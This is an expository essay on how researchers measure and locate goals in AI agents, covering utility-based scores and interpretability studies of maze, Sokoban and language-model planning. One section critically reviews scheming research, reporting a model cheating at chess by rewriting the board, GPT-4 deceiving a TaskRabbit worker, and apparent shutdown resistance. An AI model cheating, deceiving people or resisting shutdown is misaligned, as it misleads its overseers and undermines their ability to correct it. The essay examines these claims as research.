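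A commenter on the post objects that the two behave alike in the mazes that happened to be used, but wouldn't in *every* maze. If they did, the commenter argues, the difference inside would be irrelevant. The first point is right about most real systems. A maze with 40 doors, each open or shut, has more than a trillion possible layouts, so a table with a separate entry for each could not fit into the cheese agent's 3.5 million parameters. An agent of that size would need a more compact method to cope with all of them, though not necessarily a search. The post leaves open how much rules of thumb can handle.

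The second half is wrong, because we can do more to an agent than put it in mazes. The table agent and the target agent described earlier could take identical routes in every layout, but we could redirect only the target agent by changing a single state. This difference matters to anyone who wants to correct an agent's goal or know what further training might do to it.

### Everything maximises something

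Researchers often express a goal as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, and call an agent a maximiser if it does whatever makes that number highest. Without some limit on the function, this is true of everything. For any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation, we can write:

U(situation, action) = 1 if the agent takes that action in that situation, and 0 otherwise

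We can always construct a utility function U that an agent maximises perfectly. We can do the same for a stone, by assigning 1 to lying still, or for a pigeon that keeps pecking even when this loses it food. But we can write U down only once we know everything the agent does, so U cannot help us predict its behaviour. By contrast, after watching the agent in ten mazes, we could hypothesise that it wants the cheese, and its behaviour in the eleventh could show that we were wrong.

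Saying that an agent maximises a utility function is informative only if we restrict which functions count. We could let utility depend on what happens in the world but not on the agent's own actions, or we could penalise complicated functions. Xu and Rivera favour *sparse* functions, which give reward in only a few situations, because an agent can do well on one only by heading for those situations from far away.

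### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the intentional stance into a number. They compare how well two hypotheses predict an agent's choices: that it is pursuing a given utility function, and that it is choosing at random. Since an agent can pursue a goal clumsily, the first hypothesis includes an adjustable level of competence, β. For a single choice, it gives each option a the probability

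P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / (sum of exp(β × U(b)) over all options b)

which is the softmax formula from the two-button agent, with utilities in place of the Hs. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best option more and more reliably, and if β is negative, it favours the worst. The score uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

score = average of [log₂ P(option chosen) − log₂ (1 / number of options)]

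Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, equally often. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best β is about 0.69, because it makes P(cheese) exactly 0.8. The score is then 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1, or about 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make it 0.19.)

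| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best β | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always | infinite | 1 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.28 |
| Never | minus infinity | 1 |

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They mention that the score for consistent failure could be made negative instead.

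The scores measure evidence, which accumulates over repeated choices. If the mouse makes 20 choices and goes to the cheese in 16, the hypothesis that it pursues cheese with this level of competence makes that sequence about 47 times as probable as random choice does. When an agent makes a series of moves, the formula replaces U with an estimate that includes the value of later steps, and the scores for the moves add up. A long task can therefore produce a much higher score than a short one.

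If we don't know the agent's utility function, we can search a class of them for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, using agents that behaved optimally for a known reward. They gradually enlarged the region where the agents earned the reward. The score for the true reward fell because more ways of moving would have earned it, but the score for the best-fitting function stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a function that valued only those squares predicted their behavior better than the true reward did.

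The score also depends on what we allow the utility function to be about. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time and scores 0 for cheese, but it scores 1 bit if turning left can itself have utility. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. The score also describes only the situations in which we observed the agent. Before the food went bad, the model-free and model-based agents at the lever would both have scored 1 bit for food, although only the model-based one stopped pressing afterwards.

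### Unable or unwilling?

A mouse that finds the cheese only 80 per cent of the time might have a poor sense of smell or only a mild interest in cheese. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of agents in a grid world, likewise warns that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how much of its ability a model uses:

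goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but every reading is slightly off. Picking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but only reaches 16 cm. It scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its measuring allows.

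Everitt and colleagues tested a model's capabilities by giving it the parts of the task separately. They asked it to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated a builder that made the same errors but always stacked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while the program randomly changed a fifth of the model's actions and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

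Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, though newer models have since overtaken all eight. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement, which lowered its goal-directedness score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to make it fully goal-directed.

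The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks and, apart from the Gemini models, in a similar order on a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. If goal-directedness were only a way of describing models, we would have little reason to expect the order to carry over between tasks. This is modest evidence, since all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

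A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far it pursued the goal in the prompt, and they point out that its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing brevity effectively. The method also assumes models do their best on the small tasks. If a model is careless there too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

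### When the goal is known and the behaviour isn't

Even someone who knows exactly what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent maximises a known utility and has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the environment where an observer has watched it. They then prove how much the observer can infer about its choices in a changed environment.

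In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to recover. The patients then start taking a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at one level. Two causal models of the disease fit the earlier records equally well, but they have opposite implications once the drug arrives:

| Patients who recover | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
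| In the records, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, on the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, on the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI that has learned the first model will keep giving treatment 1, and one that has learned the second will switch to treatment 0, even though they had the same goal and made the same choices until the drug arrived.

Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer *can* be sure. In this example, the AI is certain to prefer treatment 1 only if

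P(that blood pressure, and recovery with treatment 1) + P(that blood pressure, and no recovery with treatment 0) > 1

In the records, the two terms are 0.4 and 0.2. Neither term can exceed the share of patients who already had that blood pressure, so their sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of the patients had it. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, we can't rule out any choice from its past behaviour.

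This limits what an observer can infer about an agent's beliefs. The observer can infer even less if the agent may have learned a substitute for the intended goal, as the CoinRun agents did. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer who knows nothing about how the substitute relates to the intended goal can't rule out any choice the agent might make in a new environment. If the two goals are closely correlated, some bounds still hold, but they are looser.

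These results are a problem for an interpretationist who considers only what an agent has done so far, since the two medical AIs would then have the same beliefs until the day they chose differently. More plausibly, they differed all along, because they *would* have chosen differently if the drug had arrived sooner. An interpretationist can accept this by counting what an agent would do as part of its behaviour. But what it would do depends on how it is built, so the facts that make one description better than another are then facts about the agent.

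### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard reject this conclusion. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits a chosen model, not an underlying property of the system. Several of their arguments are variations on the mouse example.

In the first example, the maze contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores 0 for a utility it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest score available in such a case, so the mouse still counts as maximally goal-directed. But a score of 0 here means only that this maze provides no evidence about whether the mouse has the goal of obtaining cheese. A hungry mouse may search every corner of an empty maze while a well-fed one sleeps, and both will score 0 for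 obtaining cheese, so the measure can fail to detect a goal that the mouse does have.

In the second case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model, because its moves lead to different states, though all with the same utility. The formula gives a score of 0 on either set-up, because softmax gives two options with equal utility a probability of one half each, whatever β is.

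Their argument is stronger on the question of how finely to specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger? Would it still go for the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow? A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. However long we watch, we can always add a further condition that the behaviour so far also satisfies. In the cliff grid, for example, a narrower goal than the one that defined the agents' reward fitted them better.

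We can settle many of these questions by testing the mouse with a different cheese or a delayed meal. Some will have no answer, but that is true of people as well. Someone who goes out for coffee may not have decided on a size, but there can still be a fact about whether they went out for coffee or for a newspaper. Likewise, an agent's goal can be indefinite in its details and still be to reach the cheese rather than the corner.

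Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the method fails when agents influence one another. If two mice race for the same cheese, each has to allow for what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to do. This is a serious practical limit, but as they say, failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

They add that anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will "of course" find it. The tests described so far contradict this. The mouse that always turns left scores 0 for cheese, the maze agent that had memorised a route came out as probably not pursuing a goal, and Heyes and Dickinson's pigeon failed their criterion. Every score does depend on a choice of utility function and variables. Speed likewise depends on a frame of reference, but everyone who measures it correctly in the same frame gets the same answer.

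### Looking inside

As part of their case against looking for goals *inside* a system, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can realise the same goal in so many ways.

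This has little bearing on probes of activations. A probe normally reads a single network while it processes many inputs, so it can rely on how that network encodes things. A classifier that compares the weights of 1,000 separately trained networks can't rely on a single encoding, because two networks may compute exactly the same thing with their internal units in a different order. The weights must also have contained the information about the task, since they determine how a network sorts points, and running a network on a few examples would presumably have revealed which task it had learned. A network that only sorts points also isn't trying to bring about an outcome, so these tasks were hardly goals.

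Xu and Rivera did use activations, with more success. They further trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies got a training signal from every fragment of the text, others from a single random fragment. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart by their activations, and could still do so when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. It placed copies trained on ten fragments in between. The copies all started from the same model, which probably helped. But the classifier detected how often the training gave feedback, not which goal resulted. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness because an agent in a maze with few rewards has to look far ahead, but a language model doesn't have to look further ahead to predict one fragment instead of many.

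Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, aims for a running log of an AI system's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes. This requires identifying whole propositions as well as active concepts, since the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also requires distinguishing beliefs from goals, which differ in direction of fit. A system can represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees, without claiming that it has a mind.

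The idea continues an older philosophical project. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis each asked how one could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Davidson's interpreter could use only the stranger's behaviour, whereas Lewis's could use every physical fact about him, including facts about his brain. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) similarly consider both a language model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

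Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that internal states are hard to interpret without a wide range of behaviour. Researchers have trained probes to read from a model's activations whether it treats a sentence as true. But a person can treat something as true without believing it, as when a barrister *accepts* that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial. We distinguish belief from acceptance by seeing how the person acts when the evidence, the stakes or the setting changes, because belief should follow the evidence in every setting, while acceptance also depends on the stakes. A probe trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" will probably respond to both belief and acceptance. The same problem arises with goals, since a state that steers an agent to the cheese might be a lasting goal or one the agent pursues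 only because of its current instructions.

Friedman and Duede compare this to studying an ostrich feather, an example they take from neuroscientists. Nobody would discover flight by examining the feather by itself. They also warn that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network. In work on a model that had learned the board game Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the pieces as black and white or according to whose turn it was. But this difference is also evidence for realism, because if the description were all in the observer's mind, both sets of labels should have worked equally well.

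Friedman and Duede's argument is convincing against probes used alone, but less so as a reason to put behaviour first. Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone which causal model an agent has learned, and Friedman and Duede note that a model may behave differently when it detects an observer. The best evidence combines internal and behavioural tests. If researchers change an internal state and the agent then heads for a new outcome by suitable means, in many different settings, they have learned something that neither a probe nor a recording of its behaviour could have shown.

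### Apes, chess and anecdotes

People adopt the intentional stance without deciding to, and sometimes on very little evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would happen by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

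According to a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games against a strong chess program. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as evidence of cheating, but the study also counted unexpected moves as "hacks" on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although such moves may simply be bad ones.

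They are also wary of experiments that give a model two conflicting instructions, such as finishing a set of problems and shutting itself down. A model that sometimes ignores the second instruction appears to be resisting shutdown. But suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. If it sometimes recommends the second dessert, nobody concludes that it is resisting anything. The two cases may have different causes, but the comparison is a reason to run the harmless version as a control before explaining the alarming one by a desire to survive.

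Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that AI systems can't scheme, and they were writing about the research available in mid-2025. Some later work meets their demands better. Højmark and colleagues, for example, kept the task the same and reversed only what the model believed the grader would reward. The resulting change in behaviour is much harder to attribute to a leading prompt or a sinister cover story, because these were the same in both versions of the experiment.

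## What has been found inside trained agents?

Imagine a very simple network that steers an agent along a corridor. One activation, c, holds the position of the cheese, and another, e, holds the position of the exit. The network uses only e to choose a move:

move right if e > the agent's position; otherwise move left

In every training level, the cheese lies at the exit, so the agent's internal representations of the two positions always agree. A probe can therefore use the cheese representation to predict the agent's moves as well as to read the cheese's position. But changing that representation doesn't affect the agent's moves, while changing the exit representation may make it turn round, which suggests that the agent is heading for the exit rather than the cheese.

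Real networks contain a lot of information like c. The agent's input is a picture of the maze, so the first activations contain everything visible in the maze, whether or not the network later uses it. A powerful probe can also compute part of the answer itself, since a large classifier could learn to find the cheese from the raw picture alone. Researchers therefore often use *linear* probes, which only add up the activations with fixed weights, and check that a probe does better on the activations than on the raw input. If a linear probe does better on the activations, this suggests that the network has computed the information, but not that the information affects what the agent does.

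Researchers test whether activations help cause an agent's behaviour by intervening on them. They can erase some activations (*ablation*), replace them with values from a run on a different input (*patching*), or add a fixed pattern to them (*steering*). If the behaviour changes as predicted, and random changes of the same size don't have the same effect, the activations help cause it. A failed intervention is weaker evidence, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Even a successful intervention may not reveal a goal. The activations just before the output completely determine the next move, but they may only trigger it without representing a goal. If a state represents a goal, changing that state should give the agent a new destination, and the agent should still be able to find its own way there.

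### The maze agent's cheese channels

In 2023, Mini and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on the maze agent that sometimes ignores the cheese and goes to the top-right corner. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, each laid out roughly like the maze. The team inspected these channels by eye and found eleven in which high values marked the location of the cheese.

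The team then tested these channels in 200 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. They replaced the eleven channels' values with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. We shouldn't expect the first figure to reach 100 per cent, because routes to two different places often begin with the same move. The second figure suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something other than the cheese.

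The team could redirect the agent with a much smaller change. When they set a single activation in one channel to a high value, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But their control was partial. For every square in a set of small mazes, they measured the typical probability of each correct step on the direct path there. It averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move about 1 per cent of the time. It was hardest to send the agent to squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

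Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. They meet Ward's criterion, because changing one value gives the agent a new destination and it still works out which corridors lead there. But the channels also describe where the cheese is, which makes them more like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu states than a separate goal. The agent treated the edited location much as it treats real cheese, and sometimes ignored it. The team had found a representation of the target's location that helps to steer the agent, but not what makes cheese, rather than something else, the target.

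The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner also depended on the layout. Using three measures of distance, the team could predict whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. Straight-line distance mattered even after the team allowed for the number of steps, as if the cheese attracted the agent more when the two were close together in the picture.

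### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward, without a built-in model of what its moves do. Its network has three layers, or stages of processing. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

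Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. A linear probe with only 160 weights predicted these directions much better from the network's numbers for a square than a similar probe did from the board itself. When the team drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets.

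These routes changed in ways that looked like planning. They grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, a short route appeared first, then a longer one replaced it because the short one was blocked. When the team made the agent wait for five moves before starting, the decoded routes predicted what it later did more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra waiting time around when the probes could reliably decode its routes.

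To test whether the routes controlled the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. Without intervention, the agent chose the short path. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short path and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long path.

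| Layer | Agent's path | Random pattern | Box's path | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between patterns. But the probes' patterns did better in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the routes the probes decode.

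In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a team at the research organisation FAR.AI examined a similar network more closely and found that they could read the plan from individual channels without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carried the future routes of the agent or the boxes. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous move cut the agent's success rate by 57.6 per cent, whereas doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

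The team also edited the channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent choose a different move:

| What the team edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next move | 98.9–99.7% |
| Channels for box routes | 86.3% |
| Probe patterns for box routes | 82.5% |
| Channels for the agent's route | 53.2% |
| Probe patterns for the agent's route | 20.7% |

According to the team, the results with probes were weaker because the probes had also relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan, like c in the corridor. The channels for the agent's route scored low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. These figures aren't comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, who edited many squares repeatedly and looked at how the agent solved a whole level. The best results came from channels that hold only the next move, so a high success rate doesn't by itself indicate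 a goal.

The team also studied the network's weights and could explain how it builds a plan. Short stretches of route start at boxes and targets, and each round of computation extends them. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and remove it. When two routes for the same box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the team cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. The agent had trained only on boards 10 squares wide, but the team got it to solve one 40 squares wide by strengthening the weights that extend routes.

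The network can also store a move for later. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, one channel holds the second box's move until the first box has passed. The stored move is a plan for a future action, but storage alone doesn't make it an intention.

According to the FAR.AI team, the network is a mesa-optimizer because the values along a route estimate how good that route is. Unlike the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step, these estimates don't account for a route's length. The network still usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The team used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

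The evidence that the network searches for routes is convincing, but it is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Routes start from targets because of how the weights are arranged, and the interventions changed how the agent moved boxes but not where it was trying to move them. Both studies therefore found plans that control behaviour, but only indirect evidence of a state that represents the goal of those plans.

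### A language model in a grid world

A language model learns from text about many subjects, so its internal states may be much harder to interpret than those of an agent that plays one game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to interpret the internal states of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The team drew grids in text, with letters marking the agent and the goal, and asked the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to dense mazes.

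The model chose worse moves in larger and denser grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The team then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of the model's moves were non-optimal, but 75 per cent of those went towards the key, though some may have done so by chance. In another test, the model could take either of two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key. The team suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key distracted it from the goal in the prompt,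 much as the top-right corner distracts the cheese agent.

To look for a map inside the model, the team recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it started to reason. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square was agent, goal, wall or open floor. A nonlinear probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It was good at finding the goal and the agent, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label, and it was poor at finding walls. Even in the largest grids, its top prediction for the goal or the agent was less than two squares off on average.

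A linear probe managed only 39.1 per cent, and the team took this as a sign that the model encodes the grid in a nonlinear way. But this probe would have done badly in any case. It adds up its inputs, so its score for calling a square the goal has the form

score = (a sum over the activations) + a × column + b × row + a constant

The activations raise or lower this score equally for every square in a grid. The probe therefore can't pick out different squares in different grids, even if the model encodes the goal's position in the simplest possible way.

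Next, the team asked whether the model's moves made sense given the decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on that map, but about 87 per cent were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid accounts for the model's moves better than the decoded map does. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. The team concludes that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. This is possible, but of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 per cent, depending on the size of the grid, were right on the real one. Some of the errors must therefore come from the probe rather than the model.

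The team also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. Their best probe identified the next move 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Over the same period, the probe's accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. This could mean that reasoning turns a picture of the grid into a choice of move. But the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its written reasoning, so the later activations may simply reflect what it has just written. Longer plans were hard to find, and the probe got the first five moves right in at most 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would do so in about 0.1 per cent, though a guesser who assumed that the agent tends to keep going straight would do better.

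Finally, the team patched the model's activations using pairs of grids in which they had moved either the agent or the goal, so that no move was best in both. Replacing the activations at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer changed it when the team did this in the text of the grid or just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is almost the same as showing it the other grid, so we learn little about which internal state matters. The information may be spread across layers, or the decoded map may play no part in choosing the move. The study found a rough map and a correlate of the next move, but didn't establish whether either one causes behaviour. It also didn't find a state for the goal itself, which came from the prompt.

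### Function vectors

Language models can work out a task from examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model will probably answer "small". A *function vector* is a pattern of activations that represents the task, here giving the opposite, independently of any particular word. Researchers get one by averaging certain activations over many prompts that demonstrate the same task. When they add it to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model tends to perform the task on the word in that prompt.

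Researchers at Anthropic did something similar with the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then suppressed the activations for finding an opposite and inserted activations for finding a synonym, taken from an English prompt. The model answered with a synonym in all three languages. The inserted activations began to work only at about four times their normal strength, so the experiment is better evidence that they can produce this behavior than that they normally do.

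The same function vector leads to different words depending on the input, so it is more than a trigger for a fixed output. But the model finishes the task in a word or two and never has to adjust to the results of its own actions. The vector is therefore more like an instruction than a goal that organises behaviour over time.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The same Anthropic team found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one fragment of text at a time, sometimes chooses the rhyme for a couplet's second line before writing the line, then writes towards it. The alternative would be to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the team's result and tries to reproduce it in smaller models.

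The Anthropic team used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that describes the activations as a combination of *features*, many of which people can interpret. Features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and the features were for "rabbit" and "habit". The team then suppressed the features for the planned word and inserted one for another word. In a sample of 25 poems, the second line ended in the inserted word 70 per cent of the time, and the rest of the line often changed to lead up to it. Making the same change at other positions did not have this effect. However, the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

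*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a strict test for planning of this kind. The same representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must write "an" before it, not "a". In some models, features for "accountant" caused the model to write "an", and removing them changed the output. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

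### A rhyme that is readable but unused

Many other models also seem to represent the rhyme by the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from activations at the line break than from those at the start of the second line. But in ordinary text, probes trained to predict eight fragments ahead did no better than guesses based on how common each fragment was.

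Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Patching at the line break shifted Gemma-3-27B to the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching at the line break had almost no effect at any layer, even though the probe could detect the rhyme there. Patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in these models.

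Qwen and Llama probably keep attending to the word they have to rhyme with. Information about that word also reaches the line break, but the models don't use it there. An observer with only the probe results would have attributed the same plan to all three models, even though in Qwen and Llama the line break held only information that correlated with the rhyme.

Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Changing only the information these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time. This result still doesn't establish that Gemma has chosen a word, because the test counted any ending with the right sound. Gemma might store only the rhyme it needs and find a suitable word later. The stricter test would also require the change to affect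 the words that lead up to the ending.

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Inserting a feature for a new rhyme had a large effect at a single position, the last one in the prompt, where the next word was the rhyme itself. In one case, the probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin reports that the same intervention has no effect at the line break in these models. The result therefore concerns how the models choose the next word, and isn't evidence that they write towards a word they have already chosen.

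Jacopin calls this an early, irrevocable *commitment*, meaning that later layers don't reverse a choice that earlier layers made. It is much weaker than a traveller's commitment to fly home on Sunday, because it lasts only while the network computes one word.

*What's the plan?* reports that a simpler steering method can change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. As with Ma and Rui's result for Gemma, a changed ending alone doesn't show whether the earlier words were leading up to it.

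### Unspoken words that affect behaviour

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, provides clearer evidence of planning. The researchers wanted to find concepts that a model has in mind, in the sense that it could put them into words, even if it doesn't. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations affects the network's final activations, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

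J = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at this layer)

The researchers combine J with the step that turns final activations into words, which gives them a pattern for each word in the model's vocabulary. They can use these patterns to read which words the model is disposed to produce, or to swap one word for another without changing the rest of the activations.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a first line that ended in "night". At the start of the second line, the pattern for "fight" was active, and the model ended the line with "the coming fight". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change affected both the rhyming word and the word before it, as the strict test for planning requires. This single example doesn't show how often the replacement works, but it does show the model using a plan for the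 end of the line.

The same method worked on unspoken steps in reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model activated "spider" and answered 8. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These states are intermediate conclusions about the world, so they are more like beliefs than plans or goals.

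To compare these word patterns with more ordinary probes, the researchers built a probe for each unspoken step and split it into a part that the word patterns could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant word patterns fixed. Most of what the probe picked up therefore had little direct influence on the answer.

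Whether a model uses a state can also depend on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" was active in its network whatever the researchers asked. When they swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So an intervention's success or failure on one task doesn't show whether the model uses the state in others.

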